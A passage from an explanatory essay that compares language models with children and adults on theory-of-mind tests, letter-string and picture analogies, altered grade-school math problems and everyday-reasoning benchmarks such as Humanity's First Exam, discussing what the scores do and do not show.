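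### Matching answers and matching the computation

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers using "theory of mind" to mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable studies measured whether the answers matched, while most of the critical ones altered the stories to find out whether the computation matched, so both groups could be right.

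Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot and the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on the forehead looks in a mirror. A child who reaches for their own forehead seems to recognise the reflection as their own. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detected a red dot. The robot would behave as the child does without recognising itself, but this would not mean that the test is useless for children.

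This also answers a dilemma that Ullman summarises from the first version of Kosinski's paper: either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it in people. Ullman rejects the choice because researchers know more about children than how they answer the tests, including that children have heard far less language than a model has processed. As Ned Block argued about intelligence, the process behind an answer can matter as well as the answer.

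Passing an altered story can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues use "training away" for a developer's habit of updating a model on the items it failed. The model then scores higher without changing its method, like a lookup table that gains an entry after every mistake. Ullman's eight stories have been public since 2023, so a later model that passes them may have learned either those stories or something more general. Hu and colleagues recommend reducing this problem by using openly available models that their developers no longer update.

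A test can show more about how a model reaches its answers by changing the situation while keeping the principle. In the AGENT benchmark, a model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. The test then shows a barrier with a hole in it. The model can apply what it learned to this new scene if it learned that people avoid needless effort, but not if it learned only about bridges.

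This is still indirect evidence. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing from animal research, where scientists build a case from several kinds of experiment. They discuss Morgan's Canon, the advice to explain an animal's behaviour by simpler mental abilities where possible, but warn that it may lack justification. They think Kosinski's controls were a good start and that further tests should examine whether learned associations could produce the same results.

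### Late-learned tasks before early ones

If models acquired theory of mind as children do, they should do best on the tasks that children master first. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) looked for this order by testing 22 models, released between 2023 and late 2025, on a benchmark of 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task. Scores rose over that period, from about half the answers right for models in the Llama 2 series to more than 80 percent for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

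The researchers then arranged six tasks by the age at which children usually master them. The earliest requires understanding that one person can like a food that another dislikes, and the latest that a person can hide an emotion. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 percent from the earliest task to the latest, so it did best on the one children learn last. Many other models showed a similar reversal of the order seen in children.

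Qwen-7B-Chat's score of 5 percent is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model must have consistently chosen a wrong one. It may have misunderstood the question in some regular way, but we can't tell from the score alone.

GPT-5.1 scored 96 percent on hidden emotions but only 62 percent on an earlier task about whether a person knows about something they have or have not seen. Older models missed a similar link between seeing and knowing in the story of the transparent bag. This suggests that the weakness remained in late 2025, although the items were different. GPT-5.1 generated many of the benchmark's stories, which experts then checked, so unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause of the low score.

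Tong and colleagues interpret the reversed order as a sign that models imitate theory of mind through patterns in language. That is possible, but the order alone does not establish it. A system that learns from text might do well on hidden emotions because novels often describe them, and still be reasoning about them. The models also had to answer immediately, which may have lowered some scores.

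The reversal is stronger evidence that, as with GPT-4o and o1 on CoreCognition, no single age describes a model. A six-year-old who understands hidden emotions will almost certainly know that someone has to see inside a box to know what is in it. For GPT-5.1, the first ability was a poor predictor of the second. Models can still resemble children in some ways. In Tan, Cardinal and colleagues' *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), the largest models made errors on theory-of-mind questions more like those of abler children, while the smallest models made errors more like those of less able children.

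## Analogy puzzles given to children and to models

A false-belief story requires a lot of everyday knowledge, such as what people can see through clear plastic, so a model may fail it for reasons that have little to do with reasoning about minds. Letter-string analogies require almost no such knowledge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced them in the 1980s to study how people make analogies. A typical one is "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?"

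### One puzzle in three alphabets

When asked what ijk becomes if abc becomes abd, most people answer ijl. They see that the last letter of abc has changed to the next letter of the alphabet and make the same change to ijk. The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, but people seldom choose this literal rule.

To complete "abc is to abd as ijk is to ?", a solver has to find the relation between abc and abd and know which letter follows k. A language model has processed i, j, k and l in that order many times, so it might produce the l without finding the relation. To remove this shortcut, researchers set the same puzzle in an invented alphabet and show the solver the whole alphabet.

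| Part of the alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b c d e f g h i j k l` | `a b c` becomes `a b d` | `i j k` | `i j l` |
| `x y l k w b f z t` … `q a h v g m` | `x y l` becomes `x y k` | `q a h` | `q a v` |
| `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {` | `* @ %` becomes `* @ !` | `^ # ~` | `^ # $` |

In the shuffled alphabet, k comes right after l, so the last letter has again moved forward one place. The letter after h is v, so the answer is q a v. Someone who used the usual alphabet would answer q a i, so knowing the usual order can now lead to a wrong answer. The symbols have no order that children learn by heart, so a solver has only the list and the idea that each item in a list has a next one.

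### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to GPT-3. The GPT-3 version was davinci-003, which soon afterwards failed Ullman's test about the transparent bag.

The puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or sorting it. In the harder ones, the new string also differed in form from the example. For instance, if abcd becomes abce, the solver has to treat each pair in iijjkkll as one letter and answer iijjkkmm. Some combined three such differences.

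GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times theirs, so it would have had about a 64 percent chance of solving a puzzle that half the students solved. The kinds of puzzle that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3.

Letter strings had been in print for decades, so Webb and colleagues also invented a type of puzzle that could not have been in the training data. A digit matrix is a grid of numbers with the last cell empty:

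| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

The answer here is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on these too, although one student got every matrix right. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the matrix results in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download.

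GPT-3 did worse than students at choosing which of two stories had the same causes and effects as a third. It also struggled with a problem that psychologists had given to children, which was to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children were more likely to find a particular solution if they had first heard a story about a genie who moved jewels in a similar way. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 to compare the two problems, it matched all the main parts, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense. They concluded that it could draw the analogy but lacked knowledge of physical objects.

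The researchers called GPT-3's ability "emergent" because nobody had trained it directly on analogies. They did not claim that GPT-3 worked as people do, and noted that it kept no memory of earlier problems to draw analogies from later.

### Altered letters, matrices and stories

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tested whether this ability holds up when the puzzles change but the reasoning required stays the same. Mitchell had worked with Hofstadter on computer models of letter-string puzzles. The two researchers made 28 shuffled alphabets, each with two to twenty letters out of place, and nine lists of symbols. About 260 people and three GPT models attempted puzzles that used these sequences and the ordinary alphabet.

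On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell in altered alphabets, most with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent of these puzzles right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. The gap narrowed on harder puzzles, mainly because people found them hard too. When the new string differed from the example in three ways, people scored 26 percent and GPT-4 20 percent, which leaves little room for an altered alphabet to lower anyone's score.

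A model might fail these puzzles only because it cannot use an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked this by asking models which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter or symbol every time, and the previous letter 97 percent of the time even where letters had moved. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly in 82 percent of the cases where letters had moved.

In the digit matrices, they either moved the empty cell to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then, so they tested only the two newer models.

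| | Original matrices | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Testing only the original matrices would have put both models above people. Moving the gap changes neither the digits nor the rule, and in a separate check GPT-4 correctly identified the empty cell in all nine positions. But when the gap is in the last cell, the answer is also the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. The models may have had a method that worked well for continuing a pattern but poorly for filling a gap inside one.

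Symbols hurt the models' performance on letter strings but not on the matrices. Lewis and Mitchell had left out the matrices in which numbers rise or fall, because the symbols had no order, so the remaining rules depended only on which items recur and where. The models could therefore handle unfamiliar symbols but had trouble when a rule depended on the symbols' order.

The third set of puzzles used 18 stories. In one, a mule suspects some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but cannot reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but cannot afford them. In the non-matching story, the girl wants the records, cannot afford them, and consoles herself that they are probably boring.

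GPT-4 chose the right story 18 out of 18 times when that story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78 percent in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the original story sentence by sentence, which offered a shortcut, so they reworded it. GPT-4's score then fell from 86 to 72 percent, and people's fell from 78 to 70.

The University of Amsterdam wrote in its announcement of the results that GPT-4 "struggled more than humans" with the reworded stories. GPT-4's score fell further than people's, but it fell by only five answers and was still slightly higher than theirs. Lewis and Mitchell thought 18 stories were too few to tell whether the larger drop was statistically significant. Their evidence from the matrices is much stronger, because it shows a drop of 33 points over more than a thousand puzzles.

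### Eight-year-olds and the secret code

Adults who solve puzzles online have had decades of practice with lists and patterns. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared four models, then among the best available, with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine at a Montessori school in the Netherlands.

Everyone solved five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters and in a list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were letters of a secret code. Each model worked through more than fifty slightly different versions of the set so that its average could be compared with that of a group of people.

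| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with symbols they had never seen in a sequence as with the letters they had learned at school, but every model did worse with the symbols. The University of Amsterdam summarized this as "Children score 67%, AI only 34%", where 34 percent is the four models' average on the symbols alone. With the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4o nearly matched the adults, so a developer could have truthfully announced that it solved analogies better than an eight-year-old. The same model would have scored below the children if tested with the symbols instead.

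The models' errors also differed from the children's. If ab becomes acc, then gh should become gii, but following the literal rule gives gcc. Neither the children nor the adults used this rule, but it accounted for 5 to 21 percent of each model's answers. Children's wrong answers were often quite unlike the expected ones. For example, three children shortened mmnn to mm when the answer was llnn, while GPT-4o's wrong answers to that puzzle usually contained some of the right letters.

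Yet the same type of puzzle was hard for both the children and GPT-4o. Turning mmnn into llnn requires going back one letter and treating each pair as a unit. Across the three alphabets, the children solved puzzles of this form 38 percent of the time and GPT-4o solved them 39 percent of the time.

Stevenson told the university that even young children understand intuitively that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that models lack this insight. Her team's follow-up tests of individual rules partly support her. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of its order, but the models had trouble with symbols when they had to go back one place or forward two.

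When asked directly for a symbol's neighbours, Claude 3.5 did about as well as it did with ordinary letters, but it still did worse on the analogies. At least for that model, not knowing the symbols' order cannot fully explain the drop.

The researchers also limited each of the models' answers to ten tokens, which are short pieces of text, so the models could not write out any steps first. The children had no such restriction, and a child can run a finger along the list before deciding. The comparison was fair in that children and models received nearly the same instructions, but it tested what the models could answer immediately.

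### Counting or analogy

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), the original team argued that puzzles with shuffled alphabets expose language models' poor counting. They reasoned that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet, at distances of up to two places in either direction, it answered correctly 10.8 percent of the time.

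Webb, Holyoak and Lu then let GPT-4 write and run computer code, without telling it to use code or what to look for. Their 2024 preprint shows how GPT-4 solved one puzzle in the shuffled alphabet from the table above. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become?

1. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from zero. This gave 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second.
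2. It described the change in words: the first three letters stay the same and the last moves two places.
3. It wrote more code to move the f in k w b f two places along the alphabet.
4. It answered k w b t, which is right.

When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as nearly 200 adults who solved puzzles from the same set, but it scored only 21.7 percent without code. The version that could run code scored 22.5 percent when the researchers told it not to, so the improvement came from running code. Letting the model reason in words helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

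The preprint's breakdown further supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, all without using code to measure the distance. It solved the tenth, where it did use code. Webb and colleagues also ruled out contamination as the cause of GPT-4's success by testing it on a new shuffled alphabet, on which it did equally well.

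Even with code, GPT-4 got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong in the preprint, including all 20 in which it had to replace a letter that was out of place. Many of the wrong answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. For instance, sorting x k l y w by the shuffled alphabet gives x y l k w, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. In the published paper, 38 percent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in an earlier experiment by Lewis and Mitchell.

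Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving such a puzzle requires only grasping what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, not knowing that b is the sixth letter, and that the altered puzzles were meant to test this grasp. They added that Hofstadter's puzzles were never meant to involve arithmetic, and that the code had turned strange letters into a familiar number pattern. Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is the basic use of analogy.

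I think the experiment with code refutes the suggestion that GPT-4 could only imitate puzzles from its training data. In the worked example, the code looked up positions and carried out a shift, but GPT-4 itself identified the change and inferred that it could apply to other letters.

However, "counting" is an odd name for the missing ability when a letter has moved by only one place. In Lewis and Mitchell's checks, a slightly earlier version of GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter when asked for it. But in an analogy puzzle, the solver sees l change to k and has to recognise, unprompted, that k is the next letter in this alphabet. Recognising an unnamed relation is a large part of making an analogy, so the code may have helped with more than counting.

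The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 with code solved puzzles in a shuffled alphabet about as well as adults. It does not show that GPT-4 alone could transfer a relation to a new alphabet as the Dutch children did. Webb and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with code on puzzles that used symbols, on which the models had performed worst.

### Picture analogies for three-year-olds

Much of this dispute is about which step of solving an analogy went wrong. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested the steps separately, using pictures of toys and household objects. Each puzzle shows an object before and after a change in colour, size, number or orientation, such as one toy turning into two.

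1. What changed? The solver chooses from kinds of change, such as number or size. Guessing gives 25 percent.
2. How did it change? The choices might be that one toy was added, that two were added or that one was taken away. Guessing gives 33 percent, and only solvers who got the first question right receive this one.
3. What will happen to a different object? Everyone chooses from three pictures, so guessing again gives 33 percent.

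The researchers gave each of 42 children aged three to five ten puzzles, and gave the full set to 250 adults and four vision-language models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and the open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Adults were nearly perfect at every step. The children scored well above chance at saying what had changed and how, and could apply the change to new objects.

The models were best at noticing what had changed. All but LLaVA-1.5 beat the children at recognising that a change involved colour or rotation. The models did worse at saying how an object had changed, especially when it had turned, flipped or multiplied, and worst at applying the change to a new object. The strongest model, o1, did well with colour and size but scored below the children on number and mirror images.

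The drop at the last step is a little misleading, because only solvers who got the first question right answered the second, while everyone answered the third. A model that misread the original change would therefore lower the score for applying it but not the score for the second question. Yiu and colleagues addressed this by telling the models the correct rule. The models still failed with number, rotation and mirror images, so not knowing the rule cannot fully explain their errors.

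Yiu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble transferring a relation from one object to another. Poor perception could also explain the failures. A model that has inferred the rule "turn it by 90 degrees" must still identify which picture shows an object turned by 90 degrees. If it represents orientation poorly, it will fail even if it can draw the analogy. Some models have a similar problem with shapes, representing seven- and eight-sided ones almost identically. The models' success with colour makes the perceptual explanation more likely, since applying "it turns red" to a new object also requires transferring a change.

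Other results suggest that the weaker models were hardly comparing the pictures. In a set of trials where nothing had changed, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time. Models also often gave different answers when the same puzzle came up again, especially at the last step.

On the puzzles with everyday changes, o1 erred most often where the children did, and where adults took longest to answer. Yiu and colleagues caution that this does not mean the model and the children work in the same way. Without the helping questions about what had changed and how, the children were worse at predicting the result on the harder kinds of change. Leaving the questions out made no difference to o1's score on number, but lowered it on rotation and raised it on mirror images.

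Of the models scored in these experiments, only o1 was trained to reason at length before answering. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left such models for later work, so the letter-string scores show what models from 2022 to 2024 could do, mostly without writing out steps. The leading models of 2026 did well on Minegishi and colleagues' picture test, but that test had no invented alphabets or rotated objects, so it doesn't show how they would do on the puzzles the children solved.

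## Elementary questions with the details changed

The tests with invented alphabets kept a puzzle's rule and changed its symbols. With arithmetic word problems, a researcher can make a simpler change by replacing only the names and numbers. A child who can work out how many apples Anna has left can also work out how many pears Ben has left. If a model can solve only the problem about Anna, it may have been recalling that problem.

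### One problem in five forms

Most of these studies start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and the team expected that a bright middle-school pupil could solve them all. "GSM" stands for "grade school math", which suggests a comparison with children, but the collection includes no children's scores. GPT-3 solved about a third of the test problems after further training on similar ones, and by March 2023 GPT-4 solved 92 percent.

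Researchers have changed the problems in several ways to test whether such scores come from memory. The fruit-picking problem below follows an example by researchers at Apple, while the bus problem and the new names and numbers are invented.

| Form | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |
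| New names and numbers | Maya picks 37 plums on Friday, 65 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many does she have? | 176 |
| Extra step | Oliver picks the same kiwis, then gives half of them to a neighbour. How many does he have left? | 95 |
| Irrelevant clause | Oliver picks the same kiwis, but five of Sunday's are a little smaller than average. How many does he have? | 190 |
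| New problem | A bus sets off with 24 passengers. At the first stop nine get off and twice as many get on. How many are on board? | 33 |

A model that has memorized the original answer will say that Maya has 190 plums. A model that has learned to use every number in a question, and to subtract after the word "but", will say that Oliver has 185 kiwis when five of them are small. These wrong answers are specific enough that a model is unlikely to produce them by accident.

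### New problems of the same difficulty

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for contamination by having people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k. A lower score on these could also mean they were harder, so the team matched them to the old problems in number of steps and size of answers, and checked that people solved both sets at similar rates. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one about 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

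Some models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems in the first version of the study, and up to 8 points lower in the revised version. Scores fell across whole families of models, including many Phi and Mistral models, but those of the leading models at the time fell very little.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a second sign that models had seen the test, because a drop alone does not prove it. Language models tend to assign high probabilities to text from their training data, and the models that gave GSM8K's problems higher probabilities tended to have larger drops on GSM1k. The link was moderate, accounting for about a third of the variation in how the models ranked. Memory therefore seems to have raised some scores, but even the models with large drops could solve new problems.

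Contamination remains a problem with newer models and harder exams. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored a perfect 450 on a national exam whose questions and answers were already public. The article acknowledges that these may have been in the model's training data, but adds that rival models took the exam under the same conditions. This doesn't rule out an advantage from contamination, because companies train on different data and the runner-up was only 1.5 points behind. A new exam of matched difficulty would be a better check.

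### New numbers and a useless clause

For GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark published in October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems. They also made versions with extra steps and a set with an irrelevant clause in each problem.

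| Model | The 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Besides the drops, they cited the variation in each model's score across the 50 sets. Gemma-2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. They argued that a system that understood the problem about Oliver should do equally well whatever numbers it contains.

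Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each problem, its scores on sets of *n* problems will have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that is right 79 percent of the time on sets of 100, that is about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets should be about 18 points apart, which is more than Gemma-2 showed. Chance should produce a somewhat smaller spread than this, because every set used the same 100 templates. A pupil who makes careless slips in a fifth of her sums would also score differently from one worksheet to the next.

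The same reasoning applies to the drops. GPT-4o's drop of 0.1 points is negligible. o1-preview scored 3.3 points higher on the original problems than its average on the new sets, but its scores on single sets typically differed from that average by nearly 2 points. Gemma-2's drop of 8 points is harder to attribute to chance.

Even a real drop does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the originals, because the new numbers were sometimes larger. In the Apple paper's example template, the original problem has a total of 62 toys, but the program chooses totals between 100 and 500 for the new versions. Some models may have lost marks because they were worse at adding bigger numbers, which is a weakness in arithmetic rather than in understanding the story.

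Neither chance nor harder arithmetic explains the effect of the irrelevant clause. GPT-4o's score fell 32 points, far more than chance would produce, and saying that five of Oliver's kiwis were small doesn't make the addition harder. Some models subtracted those five, as we would expect if they had a habit of using every number in a question.

Children also often combine numbers that are irrelevant to the question. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 combined the numbers to give an answer. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and a model trained on school problems could learn the same thing. The error shows that a system is not working from the situation in the story, but it does not distinguish models from children.

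The wording of some clauses is also misleading. One problem asks what a customer should pay now, "assuming" that prices were 10 percent lower last year. Last year's prices do not affect today's bill, but "assuming" suggests that they do, because people rarely ask someone to assume something irrelevant.

By 2025 the strongest models made so few mistakes on GSM8K that many of their apparent errors were due to faulty problems in the test. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT corrected or removed those problems that year. Before the clean-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had each got 45 of the 1,319 problems wrong. On the remaining 1,209, Claude made 2 errors and Llama 17, a difference the faulty problems had hidden. The drops of 2024 no longer apply to current models, and finding questions those models get wrong means looking elsewhere.

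### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. The aim, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to measure whether a model can answer everyday questions, and slight variations on them, correctly every time.

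As Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe it, the team built the test as follows.

1. They collected popular posts from X and Reddit in which people showed newly released models making elementary mistakes.
2. They wrote or gathered 500 trial questions of this kind and sorted the abilities involved into 23 skills, such as counting objects, identifying colours and following instructions.
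3. They wrote new questions, called seeds, each aimed at a single skill.
4. They put each seed to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong.
5. Reviewers then had to agree that the question was simple to explain and easy for someone without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

This left 321 seeds, and the finished exam uses 136 of them, covering 20 skills. Each seed has three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic, making 544 questions in families of four. About a fifth of the questions are public, and DeepMind keeps the rest private to limit contamination.

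The selection also took human answers into account. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four raters had answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent.

The team therefore chose questions that people tend to get right and models sometimes get wrong. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Suppose each of the five models had a 1 percent chance of getting a question wrong. The chance of at least one wrong answer in twenty would be only 18 percent, so the team would usually have discarded the question. If each model had a 20 percent chance of error, the team would almost certainly have kept it.

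Only 3 of the 136 families test general arithmetic. This may be because models now seldom get simple sums wrong, but the number also depends on how many sums the team wrote.

The selection also makes progress look a little faster than it is. The team tested the seeds in May and June 2026 on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept the ones those models failed on. A later model with different weaknesses will do better on this set even if it is no better overall. Google is probably right that leading models have improved a great deal on the exam over six months, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

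The best models still beat the human raters on single attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly, 7 points above the raters' average. The comparison is rough, because the raters' figure is for the seeds and the model's is for all four versions. But a headline saying that AI fails questions anyone can answer would be misleading. If the raters' average refers to the final set, on more than a third of the seeds one rater in four got the answer wrong.

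### Sixteen right answers in a row

The exam's main score is much stricter than a score based on a single attempt. For each of the 136 families, it estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The score is the average of these estimates.

The models answered each question six times. A standard way to estimate from six answers how often four would all be correct is to take every possible group of four and count how many contain no errors. Six answers form 15 such groups. If one answer is wrong, only 5 of the 15 groups avoid it, so the estimate for that question is one-third. Two wrong answers leave one group without errors, and three leave none. The family's score is the product of the estimates for its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 100 to 33 percent.

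With so strict a rule, even a very accurate model should do badly if its errors are random. For a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 percent. It could make that many errors and still get so many families entirely right only if the errors were concentrated in the same families.

Astra's errors clustered within families. It answered each of the 544 questions six times and got about 72 of the 3,264 answers wrong. If those errors had been scattered at random, it would have lost credit for about 56 of the 136 families. It lost only as much credit as if it had failed about ten families completely and got everything else right, which is about seven errors for each family lost. Each question could account for at most six errors, so in some families the model must have gone wrong on two or more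 of the four versions.

The pattern of errors within a family can suggest a cause. The table gives the number of correct answers out of six for each version in three invented families.

| Family | Seed | Variation 1 | Variation 2 | Variation 3 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Occasional slips |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | A shortcut that fails on one version |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | A weakness in the skill itself |

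Repeating a question can expose lucky guesses but not shortcuts, because a shortcut gives the same answer every time. In family B, only the second variation exposes the shortcut. If Astra's errors were mainly like those in family A, it would have scored about 70 percent. Its actual score is consistent with a mixture of errors like those in families B and C, and errors on several versions of the same question are more typical of C.

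The 16-answer score cannot distinguish B from C, because both families get zero. Explaining why a model failed requires its answers to each version.

The other models also did better than random errors would predict. The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. If errors were random, that would give 52 to 72 percent for 16 in a row, but they averaged 85.8 percent. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

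Kelly and colleagues put more weight on their Family Reliability Gap, the percentage of families a model solves at least once minus the percentage it solves every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. But all the models they compared in detail solved between 98.5 and 100 percent of families at least once, so the gap is nearly equal to 100 minus the strict score.

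The practical effect of the bunching depends on the task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model that is right 96 to 98 percent of the time could still fail most tasks with many steps, because small errors add up. At 97 percent per step, a model would fail a 23-step task about half the time if the errors were independent, but the exam's results suggest that they are not. The model might hardly ever fail a task made up of steps it can do reliably, but repeatedly fail one that includes reading the position of a part in a photograph. Retrying the second task or taking a majority vote among several attempts would not help much.

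### Mostly mistakes in seeing

In one of the public questions, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Guessing would almost never produce this, since even four colours would allow 1,024 possible lists. In another question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four.

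Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of all wrong answers to visual perception. According to Rojas, mistakes about positions, directions and paths make up 31 percent of the total, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, include pictures. But even if the remaining 27 percent of errors all came from questions without pictures, a question with a picture would still have produced about twice as many errors on average as one without. The difference would be larger if some of those errors came from picture questions too.

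Longer reasoning helped the models much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This would make sense if they had never represented the relevant detail, as with the seven- and eight-sided shapes.

It can be hard to attribute an error to a single skill. The team wanted each question to test one skill and classified the neon sign question as colour identification, but a model also has to read the words, find the third letter of each and keep the colours in order. A model that identified every colour correctly but confused the second letter with the third would still give a wrong list.

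The exam is weak evidence against a model's reasoning, because a model that miscounts mugs may still be able to reason about mugs it has counted correctly. It is better evidence against the broader comparison with a child. The website Kaggle, which hosts the exam, described the unevenness as "jagged intelligence", a term Rojas explains as outperforming people in one field while failing a task a child could do. But the published human figures are for raters, not for children of any stated age, so we can only guess how a six-year-old would do on the exam.

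### SimpleBench and the car wash

Findings of this kind go out of date quickly. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, social behaviour and trick wording. In one of its public examples, a cook drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan minute by minute. The question asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute and, as a distraction, gives enough figures to calculate how many she added. The answer is none, because they have melted.

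In the autumn of 2024, the best model scored about 42 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for people. The project's website later included a statement that people outperformed every model tested, including the leader at the time, Claude Fable, at 81.9 percent. That statement is now crossed out, presumably because a later model has scored higher.

The human lead was already doubtful before the site's owners crossed it out. It was 1.8 points, or about four questions out of roughly 200, and the human average came from only nine people. With nine different people or a different 200 questions, the model might already have been ahead. The 40-point lead in 2024 was far too large to explain by the choice of people or questions. Both comparisons were with people who had a high-school education, so neither can be used to assign an age to a model.

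A single question is even weaker evidence. In February 2026, a question spread widely on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Many chatbots recommended walking such a short distance, and people posted the replies as proof that AI cannot reason.

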